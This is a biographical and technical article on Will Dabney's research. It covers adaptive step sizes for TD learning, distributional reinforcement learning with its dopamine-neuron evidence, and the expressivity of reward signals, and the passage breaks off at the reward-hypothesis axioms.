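# Will Dabney: from doctoral research at UMass Amherst to Google DeepMind

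## Education and doctoral work on step sizes

Will Dabney is a reinforcement learning researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His colleague David Abel names him as leader of the Agency team there. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Dabney is best known for distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole spread of future reward instead of only its average. He wrote a book on the subject, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, with Marc Bellemare and Mark Rowland. His doctoral research addressed the older and simpler problem of how far a program should move its estimates each time it receives new evidence.

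### From Oklahoma to DeepMind

In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, *Adaptive Step-Sizes for Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney (2014) traces his interest in AI to age twelve, when his stepfather prompted him to write a program that played 20 questions and improved when it guessed wrong, which he sold to his sister for $10. He earned degrees in computer science and mathematics from the University of Oklahoma in 2007. Amy McGovern's undergraduate course there gave him his first formal introduction to AI, and her research programme for undergraduates introduced him to reinforcement learning.

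Dabney went to the University of Massachusetts Amherst to work with Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton. Barto supervised his dissertation and chaired its committee, whose other members were Sridhar Mahadevan, Benjamin Marlin and Hari Jagannathan Balasubramanian. Dabney received his PhD in 2014.

Dabney went to Amazon next. *RLPy* (Geramifard, Dann and colleagues, 2015), a paper on a software toolkit that Dabney helped to write, lists him at the company's Seattle address and includes a note that most of the work predated Amazon's involvement. His job there and the date of his move to DeepMind are unconfirmed. He was publishing with the DeepMind researchers Bellemare and Rémi Munos by 2017, and Abel's CV lists Dabney as his host for an internship at DeepMind in the summer of 2019.

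### Values, errors and steps

A robot stands in a corridor of three squares with a charging dock at the end. The robot is the agent, and its square is its state. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 10, and every other move earns nothing. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. Here γ is 0.9, so later rewards count for less. If the robot always moves towards the dock, the return is 10 from the nearest square, 9 from the middle one and 8.1 from the farthest. A value function assigns each state its expected return.

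The robot has to learn these numbers. In temporal difference (TD) learning, it compares its estimate for the current state with a target, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The difference between the two is the TD error. The robot then moves its estimate by a fraction α of that error, where α is the step size.

Suppose all estimates start at zero and α is 0.5. On the first walk, only the last move produces an error of 10, which raises the estimate for the square nearest the dock to 5. On the second walk, the middle square's target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. Each walk carries information about the dock one square further back along the corridor.

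With α at 0.01, the estimate for the nearest square takes 69 walks to get halfway to its true value, and the robot wastes most of its experience. With α at 2.5, the estimate jumps from 0 to 25, then to −12.5 and 43.75. Each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the estimates diverge.

A step size of 2.5 is obviously too large for a table of three squares. But most problems have too many states for a table, so the program must use function approximation, a formula that computes values from a description of the state. In the linear case, the description is a list of numbers called features, φ, and the value is their weighted sum, w·φ, where the program learns the weights w. A step size that looks small can now be far too large. If a state has one active feature equal to 20, each update changes the prediction by α × 20² times the error. At α = 0.01, that is four times the error, so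 the prediction overshoots its target and ends up three times as far away as it began. The safe step size depends on the scale of the features, which differs from problem to problem, so researchers usually find it by guessing and checking.

### The 2012 bound

Dabney and Barto (2012), in *Adaptive Step-Size for Online Temporal Difference Learning*, derived a ceiling on the step size that the program can compute as it learns. Write r for the reward and φ′ for the features of the next state. The TD error is

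δ = r + γw·φ′ − w·φ

and the update adds αδe to the weights. Here e is the eligibility trace, a fading record of recently active features, through which one error can also correct earlier predictions. Now recompute the error on the same transition with the new weights. Both the prediction and the target have moved, because both depend on w, and the algebra gives

new δ = δ × [1 + α e·(γφ′ − φ)].

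When the product e·(γφ′ − φ) is negative, the error shrinks as α grows from zero, reaches zero at α = 1/|e·(γφ′ − φ)|, and changes sign beyond that. Past twice that value, its magnitude is larger than before the update. The rule therefore sets the step size at each step to the smaller of the previous step size and 1/|e·(γφ′ − φ)|.

For example, let φ = (1, 1, 0), φ′ = (0, 1, 1) and γ = 0.9, with no earlier trace, so e = φ. Then γφ′ − φ = (−1, −0.1, 0.9), its dot product with e is −1.1, and the ceiling on the step size α is about 0.91. If the weights start at zero and the reward is 1, an update at the ceiling raises the first two weights to 0.91. The prediction and the target, 1 + 0.9 × 0.91, are then both about 1.82. At α = 2, the prediction would be 4 and the target 2.8, so the error would change from 1 to −1.2.

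The argument depends on that negative sign. If the current state has a single feature of 1 and the next state has the same feature at 2, the product is +0.8. Each update then raises the target faster than the prediction, so no positive step size reduces the error on that transition. Dabney and Barto present the bound as a guarantee that online TD learning with linear function approximation will not diverge, then go further and use it as a heuristic for setting the step size.

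The bound worked well as a heuristic. They compared it with methods including HL(λ), which computes step sizes from counts of visits to each state and so needs a finite set of states, and Autostep, which adjusts a separate step size for each weight by gradient descent. They report that the bound outperformed all existing methods, and it has no settings of its own to tune. But few methods existed to compare it with, and two years later Dabney still described research on adaptive step sizes for reinforcement learning as "peculiarly limited".

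### The dissertation

In his dissertation, Dabney broadens the aim to algorithms that "just work" on any problem. In the second chapter, he explains why the large literature on step sizes in optimisation transfers badly to reinforcement learning. That literature mostly assumes a fixed target, but a reinforcement learning agent changes its behaviour as it learns, which changes both the states it visits and the values it must estimate.

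In Chapter 3, Dabney examines experimental method, arguing that nobody can show the benefit of removing a parameter while papers don't report how much tuning it needs. He surveyed 40 reinforcement learning papers from three 2013 conferences. Among those with experiments, 87% did not mention how the researchers had chosen their parameters, only 42% gave error bars or any other information about variance, and almost half used a single test problem.

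Dabney illustrates the danger with Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must get up a hill. Algorithm A seems to beat algorithm B, but the difference is not significant, and both are close to the best possible score, which leaves little room to tell them apart. On a harder version of the task, B wins clearly. Dabney then discloses that A used the best of 10 hand-picked settings and B the best of 100,000 random ones. His remedies include reporting how often an algorithm fails, measuring how hard its parameters are to tune, and testing on a shared set of 15 problems, six with discrete states and nine with continuous ones.

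In the fourth chapter, Dabney separates choosing the length of an update (the adaptive scalar step size) from correcting its direction (which he calls update whitening). Some methods change both by replacing the single number α with a matrix. To choose the length, he derives new algorithms for Sarsa(λ), a relative of TD learning that estimates the value of actions and so can choose between them. VES sets the step size from running estimates of variance, while the PARL family adapts "passive-aggressive" updates. He reports that VES and PARL2, a member of that family, did at least as well as Sarsa(λ) with an optimised step size, even though the new methods were not tuned.

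Chapter 5 of the dissertation covers the direction of updates. The same value function can often be written with different sets of weights, and an ordinary gradient update changes the function differently depending on which set is used. Natural gradients correct for this by measuring distance between functions rather than between sets of weights. Dabney built TD algorithms that use natural gradients, including versions whose computation per step grows only linearly with the number of weights, and found that they performed better than the ordinary versions.

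### Limits of the bound, and its successors

The 2012 rule uses one step size for all features, and that step size can only fall. Suppose a feature has the value 20 once, in a state whose successor has no active features. The product is −400, so the step size drops permanently to 0.0025. Another feature whose value is always 1 would then need about 277 visits to halve its error, even though its own values didn't require such a small step size. This matters most for an agent whose behaviour is still changing, because it may need to learn quickly again later.

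*TIDBD* (2018) gives every feature its own step size, which can rise as well as fall. Its developers compared it with the 2012 bound. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) describes how the algorithm stores the logarithm of each step size and a trace of recent changes to the matching weight. The step size grows when a new correction points the same way as the recent ones and shrinks when it points the other way. The method adds a new parameter, a step size for the step sizes, and is still linear.

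The 2012 algebra relies on fixed features, which neural networks do not have. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn from each experience once, as it arrives, and then discard it. Most deep reinforcement learning instead stores experience and averages over batches, which hides the damage a single bad update can do. Without storage, the standard algorithms they tested on 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks performed close to random, even after extensive tuning. Their remedy, Stream-X, normalises inputs and rewards, stabilises the network's internal signals and limits the size of each update.

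The original limiter was an optimiser called ObGD (overshooting-bounded gradient descent), which closely resembles Dabney and Barto's rule. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) explains it through the "effective step size", essentially the share of the TD error that one update removes. A share above 1 means overshooting, which the 2012 rule prevents. Computing the share exactly in a network would require a second gradient, for the next state, so ObGD uses an upper limit that is easier to compute. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), a robotics study, gives the resulting step-size ceiling as 1/(κδ̄‖z‖₁), where z is the eligibility trace, ‖z‖₁ the sum of its absolute entries, δ̄ the larger of 1 and the size of the TD error, and κ a safety factor. For the worked example above, with κ at 2, the ceiling is 0.25, against 0.91 under the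 2012 rule. ObGD's limit is much stricter, but each update starts from a fixed maximum and reduces the step from there, so the step size can recover.

ObGD therefore takes its test for overshooting from the 2012 paper, but its formula is new. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, place both in one line of work on explicit step-size bounds for TD learning. Since Elsayed helped to devise ObGD, that is good evidence that the two are related. This connection has since weakened, because a later revision of the Stream-X paper replaces ObGD with an optimiser that divides each weight's change by a decaying record of its own recent maximum. No weight can then move by more than α, and the method no longer tests the TD error.

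Sharifnassab and colleagues also identify a flaw in the test. It checks the error after the update, when the target has moved too. If consecutive states look alike, the prediction and target rise together, and a very large step can pass the test. They make this criticism of ObGD, which has an additional safeguard against such cases, but the criticism also applies to the 2012 rule. In the worked example, the target before the update was 1, and the "safe" step moved the prediction to 1.82.

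Their alternative sets the fraction of the distance the prediction should move towards the current target, then solves for the step size that produces that move. In the example, moving the whole way takes a step size of 0.5 and puts the prediction exactly on 1. Averaged over 30 runs on simulated robots, the method scored 5,513 on the four-legged Ant against 4,898 for the earlier streaming agent, and 6,227 against 4,920 on Humanoid. Removing reward scaling lowered its Ant score only slightly, to 5,423, but cut the older agent's to 558. Removing layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal signals on a common scale, cut the new method's Ant score by more than half, to 2,323, slightly below the older agent's 2,541.

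## Learning the whole distribution of future reward

By 2017, Dabney had moved from studying how far an update should move an estimate to studying what the estimate should contain. TD learning keeps one number per state, the expected return, which can leave out important information. A robot that always collects 5 has the same expected return as one that collects 0 or 10 with equal chance, although the second robot never collects 5 and collects nothing half the time. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps the probabilities of the different returns.

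In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bellemare, Dabney and Munos trace the idea to operations research by Jaquette in 1973, Sobel in 1982 and White in 1988. In 2010, Morimura and colleagues fitted simple curves to return distributions so that an agent could account for risk. Researchers had mostly wanted the distribution for special purposes like this, but Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proposed that an agent should learn it even if its only goal is to maximize the mean return.

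They built their method on DQN (deep Q-network), DeepMind's 2015 agent, in which a neural network takes a game's screen as input and estimates the expected return of each joystick action. The usual test was Atari-57, a set of 57 Atari 2600 games on which researchers report scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player's score is 100%.

### C51

The 2017 algorithm, C51, replaces DQN's single output for each action with 51 probabilities, one for each of 51 fixed returns from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. For each action, the agent multiplies each return by its probability and adds up the results to get the mean return. It then takes the action with the highest mean.

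To learn, the agent starts from the distribution that the network predicts for the best action in the next state. It multiplies all 51 returns by the discount factor, which shrinks the distribution towards zero, and adds the reward it just received, which shifts it. The new values rarely match the 51 permitted ones, so the agent splits each new value's probability between the two nearest permitted values.

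With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, for example, the value 2.4 moves to 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16. This is nine-tenths of the way from 2.8 to 3.2, so 10% of its probability goes to 2.8 and 90% to 3.2. The split keeps the mean at 3.16 but adds a little spread that the true distribution doesn't have. Anything beyond the ends of the range moves to the nearest end, so C51 treats a return of 11 as 10.

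The network then adjusts its prediction towards this target. If the target gives the i-th return a probability mᵢ and the network predicts pᵢ, the loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ. C51 in effect estimates a number by solving a classification problem with 51 classes. Suppose the next state's prediction was 2.4 with certainty, so that the target puts probability 0.1 on 2.8 and 0.9 on 3.2, and the network currently gives these returns 0.2 and 0.5. The loss is about 0.78, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.33 if the prediction matched the target.

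Bellemare and colleagues illustrate a Space Invaders episode in which three of the available actions would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. C51 gave those actions a substantial probability of zero return and kept that outcome separate from the high returns that follow survival, whereas DQN would have averaged the two. After 50 million frames of training, a quarter of the usual amount, C51 had beaten a fully trained DQN on 45 of the 57 games.

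### What the theory guaranteed

Bellemare and colleagues also asked whether repeated updates settle on the right distribution. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which lines up two distributions quantile by quantile and averages the gaps:

W₁(U, V) = ∫₀¹ |F_U⁻¹(τ) − F_V⁻¹(τ)| dτ

Here F⁻¹(τ) is the τ-quantile, the value below which a share τ of the distribution lies. A certain 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 differ by 5 at every quantile, so the distance between them is 5. Backing both up through one step with a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9 turns the first into a certain 5.5 and the second into an even chance of 1 or 10, so the distance falls to 4.5. The distance shrinks because of the discount, since the reward shifts both distributions equally.

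For a fixed policy, each exact update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest error over all states and actions by at most γ, so any starting guess converges to the true distribution. This result depends on the distance used, because the same update is not a contraction in the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of mismatch that C51's loss is based on.

For control, where the agent improves its policy as it learns, the guarantee fails. Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which one action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal chance, so the second action is better on average by ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent's estimate of the second action is too low by 0.02. The agent then prefers the first action and passes back a certain 0 to the previous state instead of an equal chance of 1.01 or −0.99, so an error of 0.02 becomes an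 error of 1. The means differ by only 0.01, and in general they still converge quickly, but the distributions may never converge.

The algorithm also differed from the theory, because the proof used the Wasserstein distance but C51 minimised cross-entropy after a projection chosen on practical grounds. An agent sees one sampled outcome at a time, and minimising the Wasserstein distance to single samples gives the wrong answer. For example, a coin might pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If the agent predicts a payment with probability μ, the distance to a sample of 1 is 1 − μ and the distance to a sample of 0 is μ. The average distance is 0.6 − 0.2μ, which is lowest at μ = 1, so the agent would learn that the coin always pays.

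### Quantile regression

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) closed much of this gap in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns, the reverse of what C51 does. With four equally weighted values, their method would represent the certain 5 as (5, 5, 5, 5) and the gamble as (0, 0, 10, 10). It needs no preset range of returns and no projection onto a grid.

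Each learned value θᵢ estimates one quantile, at level τᵢ. When the agent draws a sample target, r + γz′, from the reward and the next state's distribution, it applies the update

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α(τᵢ − 1[r + γz′ < θᵢ])

where the bracketed term is 1 if the target falls below θᵢ and 0 otherwise. For the 0.9 quantile with a step size of 0.1, a target above the estimate raises it by 0.09 and a target below lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when nine targets in ten fall below, which is the definition of the 0.9 quantile. Only the side on which the target falls matters, and its distance has no effect.

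Dabney and Rowland's group proved that placing the quantiles at the midpoints of equal slices of probability minimises the 1-Wasserstein distance to the target, and that the combined update is a contraction when distance is measured by the largest gap between quantiles. They then tested the method in a small windy maze where chance events give the distribution of returns several peaks. The learned distribution converged to one they had estimated from 1,000 simulated runs.

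The proof covers exact updates for a fixed policy, so the instability under control remains. The Atari version, QR-DQN, also smooths the loss near zero, which the theory doesn't cover. Rowland, Munos and colleagues, with Dabney as last author, later proved that the sampled updates converge, in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023). In 2018, Rowland led work proving that algorithms of C51's type are contractions in the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities instead of quantiles.

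### Implicit quantile networks

QR-DQN learns 200 fixed quantiles for each action. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues made the quantile level an input to the network. The agent draws a random level τ between 0 and 1. The network uses cosine functions to convert τ into a list of numbers, multiplies the features it has extracted from the screen by these numbers, and outputs the τ-quantile of the return for each action. The network, called IQN, can therefore produce any quantile, and its size and the amount of training limit its precision.

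This also makes it easy to build agents that take risk into account. An agent that draws τ only from 0 to 0.1 judges each action by the worst tenth of its outcomes, and would choose a certain reward of 5 over the even chance of 0 or 10. Dabney and Ostrovski's group tried several such rules on six games. Cautious agents did much better than the risk-neutral agent on Asterix and Assault, but the most cautious did worse on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking agent did significantly worse than the neutral one on three of the six games. The group had expected risk-seeking to help exploration, and suggested that caution may work as a rule of thumb for staying alive.

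The full benchmark results, for neutral agents, were as follows.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 915% | 211% |
| IQN | 1,019% | 218% |
| Rainbow | 1,189% | 230% |

Rainbow, which Dabney helped to develop, combines C51 with five other improvements to DQN. IQN nearly matched Rainbow's performance with only the distributional change, and did slightly better on the games where agents still fell short of humans.

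The mean scores deserve caution. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1,010% for C51, then corrected it to 701% because they had let episodes of one game, Atlantis, run past the standard 30 minutes. That game accounted for the whole difference, and the median did not change. QR-DQN's mean and median also fell, to 864% and 193%, when the IQN team averaged three runs.

Later DeepMind systems have surpassed these scores. MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, reached a median above 2,000% in 2019, using about a hundred times as much experience. Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in 2020.

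### Dopamine neurons

Neuroscientists had long interpreted bursts of dopamine in the midbrain as TD errors. In the standard account, all the neurons use the same expectation of reward. Dabney conceived a project to test whether different neurons instead use different expectations, some optimistic and some pessimistic, which together describe a distribution.

The mechanism resembles the quantile update, except that the size of each adjustment depends on the size of the error. If a reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance, a neuron that weights positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones settles on a prediction of 7.5, where the weighted errors balance. A neuron with the opposite weighting settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 then produces a negative error in the first neuron and a positive error in the second. Statisticians call these balance points expectiles, and a full set of them determines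 the distribution.

In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had already made for other studies. In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, while electrodes recorded 40 dopamine neurons. In the other task, five different mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water, and the recordings covered 31 neurons.

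In the first task, the team estimated each neuron's reversal point, the amount of water at which its response changes from a dip in firing to a burst. The lowest reversal points fell between the two smallest rewards and the highest between the two largest. Estimates from one half of the trials predicted those from the other half (R = 0.58), so noise did not cause this spread. At 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it.

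The odour task gave similar results. Ten of the 31 neurons responded optimistically to the 50% odour and nine pessimistically, where an optimistic response was more like the neuron's response to the 90% odour. About three neurons in total would be expected in these two groups by chance. The most specific prediction was that neurons with a steeper response to positive errors should have higher reversal points, and they did (P = 8.1 × 10⁻⁵). Dabney and Kurth-Nelson's team then treated the measurements as expectiles and used them to reconstruct a distribution, and this reproduced several peaks of the real distribution of rewards.

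The sample was small, and most of the neurons were recorded in different sessions, so changes in a mouse's mood or thirst could have looked like differences between neurons. The team checked how eagerly the mice licked the spout and found no link between licking and a neuron's optimism. The main effects also held within the mouse with the most recorded cells.

### Later evidence from the brain

The strongest challenge is a different explanation of the same pattern. Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, asked how a population of neurons should divide the range of rewards to convey the most information with a limited number of spikes. Their answer also spreads reversal points across the distribution and links them to asymmetry. It further predicts that neurons with higher thresholds should have higher maximum responses and shallower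 response curves. Schütt and colleagues found both patterns in 39 neurons from the same mouse data, and unmodified distributional learning explains neither. But their rule for how a neuron learns its position closely resembles the distributional one, so the two theories can be combined. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* suggests that the asymmetry could arise because neurons differ in how they scale their responses to reward.

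Other researchers have found supporting evidence outside the midbrain. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports the same correlation between optimism and asymmetry in single neurons of the monkey anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region. These neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises, which the mouse recordings had not tested.

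The most direct support comes from the striatum, the main target of dopamine neurons. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) separated the mean of the expected reward from its spread. In the task, described in their 2024 preprint, some odours signalled 4 microlitres of water and others an even chance of 2 or 6. The mice licked equally for both, but activity across 13,997 neurons in 12 animals distinguished them, and different odours with the same distribution produced similar activity. Destroying the dopamine inputs disorganised this code but left the code for the mean intact. Two classes of striatal neuron represented opposite ends of the distribution. However, the code exists at the level of the population, since the preprint reports fewer individual neurons that tracked variance than responses to odour alone would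 predict.

Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) argue in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* that dopamine neurons represent when rewards will arrive as well as how large they will be. According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), the research institute in Lisbon where most of the team works, this code predicted the animals' anticipatory behaviour, and the neurons adjusted when rewards were usually delayed. The evidence again rests on few cells. The paper's supplement lists 43 identified neurons from six animals, 17 of them from a single animal.

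### Why it helps an agent that acts on the mean

C51, QR-DQN and the risk-neutral IQN all choose actions by their mean return, so it isn't obvious why learning the rest of the distribution should improve their play. C51's projection preserves the mean, as the example of 3.16 showed, so in the simple case where a program stores its distributions in a table, it makes the same choices as one that stores only means. Clare Lyle, Pablo Samuel Castro and Bellemare proved versions of this for tables and for linear approximation in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019). For methods like C51, the benefit must therefore come from how a neural network learns.

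In 2017, Bellemare and colleagues had offered several possible explanations for why learning the distribution helps. One was that a network that must predict 51 probabilities may learn more useful features of the screen than one that predicts a single number. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson's team found support for this in Ms. Pac-Man, where they could reconstruct the screen much better from a distributional agent's internal features than from an ordinary agent's. But if extra predictions per update were the whole explanation, IQN with a single quantile sample per update should have performed about as well as DQN. In experiments, it scored roughly three times as high late in training. It still learned the whole distribution over many updates, however, because it drew a different quantile each time.

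A rival explanation is that cross-entropy is easier for a network to minimise than squared error. Jesse Farebrother and colleagues tested this in *Stop Regressing* (2024). They trained networks to classify returns into bins, as C51 does, but made the target an artificial bell curve around the usual mean estimate, so the networks learned nothing about the real spread of returns. These networks did at least as well as C51. This is strong evidence that much of C51's advantage comes from the loss, but cross-entropy can't explain the gains from QR-DQN or IQN, which don't use it.

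A better explanation for the quantile methods may be that one extreme outcome cannot move an estimate very far. In *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023), Rowland, Dabney and colleagues showed that when returns are very noisy, averaging learned quantiles can estimate the mean more accurately than ordinary TD learning, even when the estimates are stored in a table.

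Two theoretical papers describe a different benefit. In *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023), Kaiwen Wang and colleagues studied algorithms that fit whole distributions of cost and use them to decide what to explore. They proved a bound on the total shortfall against the best policy over K episodes. Its leading term grows with √(V*·K) instead of the usual √K, where V* is the best policy's expected cost on a scale from 0 to 1. If V* is 0.01, √(V*·K) is one tenth of √K. *More Benefits of Being Distributional* (2024) replaces the expected cost in the bound with the variance of the return, so an agent can learn quickly wherever outcomes are predictable, even if their cost is high. These guarantees apply to algorithms designed for the proofs and do little to explain why C51 plays Atari well.

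### Optimising more than the mean

The distribution is more obviously useful when the agent's objective is something other than the mean. Dabney was the last author of *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, which Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Dynamic programming solves a long problem by working backwards from the next step, as the updates above do. The paper examines which properties of the return distribution this approach can optimise.

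Suppose an agent's goal is to maximize its chance of collecting at least 10 in total, and its last choice is between a guaranteed 1 and an even chance of 0 or 10. It should take the guaranteed 1 if it already has 9 and the gamble if it has nothing. The right choice depends on past rewards as well as the current state of the environment, so Pires and colleagues add a "stock", a running record of those rewards, to the information the agent uses.

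With the stock included, dynamic programming works for objectives that meet two main conditions. First, if one set of outcomes is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must remain so when the starting point is random. Second, discounting both sets equally must not reverse the preference. For long-running problems, small changes in the distribution must also have only limited effects on the objective. The approach can handle the average of the worst outcomes and homeostasis, where the agent tries to keep a quantity near a set level. Penalising variance directly breaks the first condition, because mixing two safe outcomes can create variance that neither had. The team built a version of DQN on these principles and tested it on such problems.

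### The collaborators and the textbook

Bellemare and Dabney share equal credit for C51. Bellemare had earlier led the work on the Arcade Learning Environment, the software behind the Atari benchmark. Dabney was first author on the quantile regression paper, and Rowland contributed to it as a DeepMind intern from the University of Cambridge. Bellemare had moved to Google Brain by the time of that paper. Munos is last author on the C51, quantile regression and IQN papers, which usually marks a senior researcher, though author order doesn't establish who had which idea. He also advised on the dopamine study. Rowland led much of the later mathematical analysis.

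In 2023, MIT Press published the textbook Dabney wrote with Bellemare and Rowland, and it is free to read online. Its final chapter covers applications to neuroscience and to systems with several agents. Also in 2023, Bellemare co-founded Reliant AI, which makes research tools for the life sciences. By 2025, Munos had moved to Meta's AI research laboratory, while Rowland was still at Google DeepMind.

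## What a reward signal can and cannot express

C51 and its successors take the reward as given. From 2021, Dabney also worked on which goals a reward can express, mostly with David Abel. Abel studied philosophy and computer science at Brown University, where Michael Littman supervised his PhD. According to Abel's CV, Dabney hosted him as an intern in 2019 and sat on his thesis committee in 2020, the year Abel joined DeepMind.

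Their starting point was the reward hypothesis, which Sutton stated in 2004. He wrote that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ..." maximizing the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. A scalar is a single number. If the hypothesis is true, an agent that could maximize any reward could pursue any goal.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

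In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguished the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to an agent. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It covers Markov reward functions, which depend on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but not on earlier history.

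"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" describes three ways a designer can define a task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The second is an ordering of policies, which allows finer distinctions than good and bad. For example, a policy that keeps a robot on its starting square can rank above one that drives it into a fire. The third is an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, so the designer can express preferences about how and when the agent reaches a goal. A reward function expresses a task if the returns it produces match the designer's ranking. For a set of acceptable policies, this normally means that every policy in the set has the same expected return from the starting state and all other policies have a lower one.

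Abel and colleagues proved that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. Suppose a robot alternates between a kitchen and a workshop, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The buttons don't affect where it goes next. The task is to press different colours in the two rooms, so the acceptable policies are red–blue and blue–red. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then either colour is optimal in each room. Any combination of optimal actions is optimal, so red–red and blue–blue are optimal too, even though they fail the task.

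Allowing one acceptable policy to score higher than the other doesn't help. Each policy's value is the sum of what it earns in the kitchen and what it earns in the workshop. The acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair both use each button once in each room, so they have the same total value. If red–blue is worth 10 and blue–red is worth 8, then red–red and blue–blue add up to 18. At least one of them is therefore worth 9 or more, which is higher than the value of blue–red.

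The reward in the workshop can't depend on which button the robot pressed in the kitchen, because the state doesn't record it. In a 2022 follow-up, Abel, Dabney and others showed that adding that information to the state solves this example.

### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. For each policy, it computes how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. The policy's expected return is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward. Each requirement on the returns is therefore a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve them together.

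Comparing the acceptable policies with every other policy could take too long, so the algorithm checks only those that differ from an acceptable policy in exactly one state. This is enough because an agent can always improve a bad policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, and the last policy before it reaches the acceptable set must be one of those checked. The algorithm searches for a reward that gives the acceptable policies equal returns and the largest possible margin, ε, over the checked policies. If ε is above zero, it outputs that reward, and otherwise it reports that none exists. In the button task, the returns of red–red and blue–blue must add up to the same total as those of the two acceptable policies, so they can't both be lower, and the largest ε is zero.

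The algorithm needs a full description of the environment, and the reward it finds may not work in another one. Abel and colleagues describe a task that requires action 1 in one state and action 2 in another. This behaviour keeps the agent in the first state in one environment and in the second state in a different environment. A reward that depends only on the state can express the task in either environment, but no single such reward works in both.

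"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" tested how common inexpressible tasks are in small environments, usually with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Such an environment has 81 deterministic policies. For each setting, the paper drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. More sets were expressible when the acceptable policies could have different returns, as long as each had a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

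They also trained an agent on a small grid with a flag and a fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious, and next to the fire they steered in a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, the agent quickly learned one of these policies from the algorithm's reward. The usual reward, +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour. The designer had already worked out the right behaviour and built it into the reward, so this result doesn't show that designed rewards are generally easier to learn from.

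### Five conditions on a goal

The 2021 paper left open exactly which goals a reward can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), by Michael Bowling of the University of Alberta, John Martin, Abel and Dabney, answered this question with a list of axioms. Abel credits Bowling and Martin with leading the work.

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" describes a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. A designer can therefore state a goal without knowing the environment. Because outcomes can be uncertain, the preferences compare probability distributions over histories, called lotteries. One policy is better than another if, from some time onward, its lottery is always preferred.

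| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Values that nobody can compare, such as justice and mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into A and B in equal proportion leaves their order unchanged | Judging a lottery by its worst outcome |
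| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Priorities so strict that no gain elsewhere can outweigh them |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor | Goals where past events reverse what is desirable next |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when the preferences rank every lottery by the expected value of some utility function, u.

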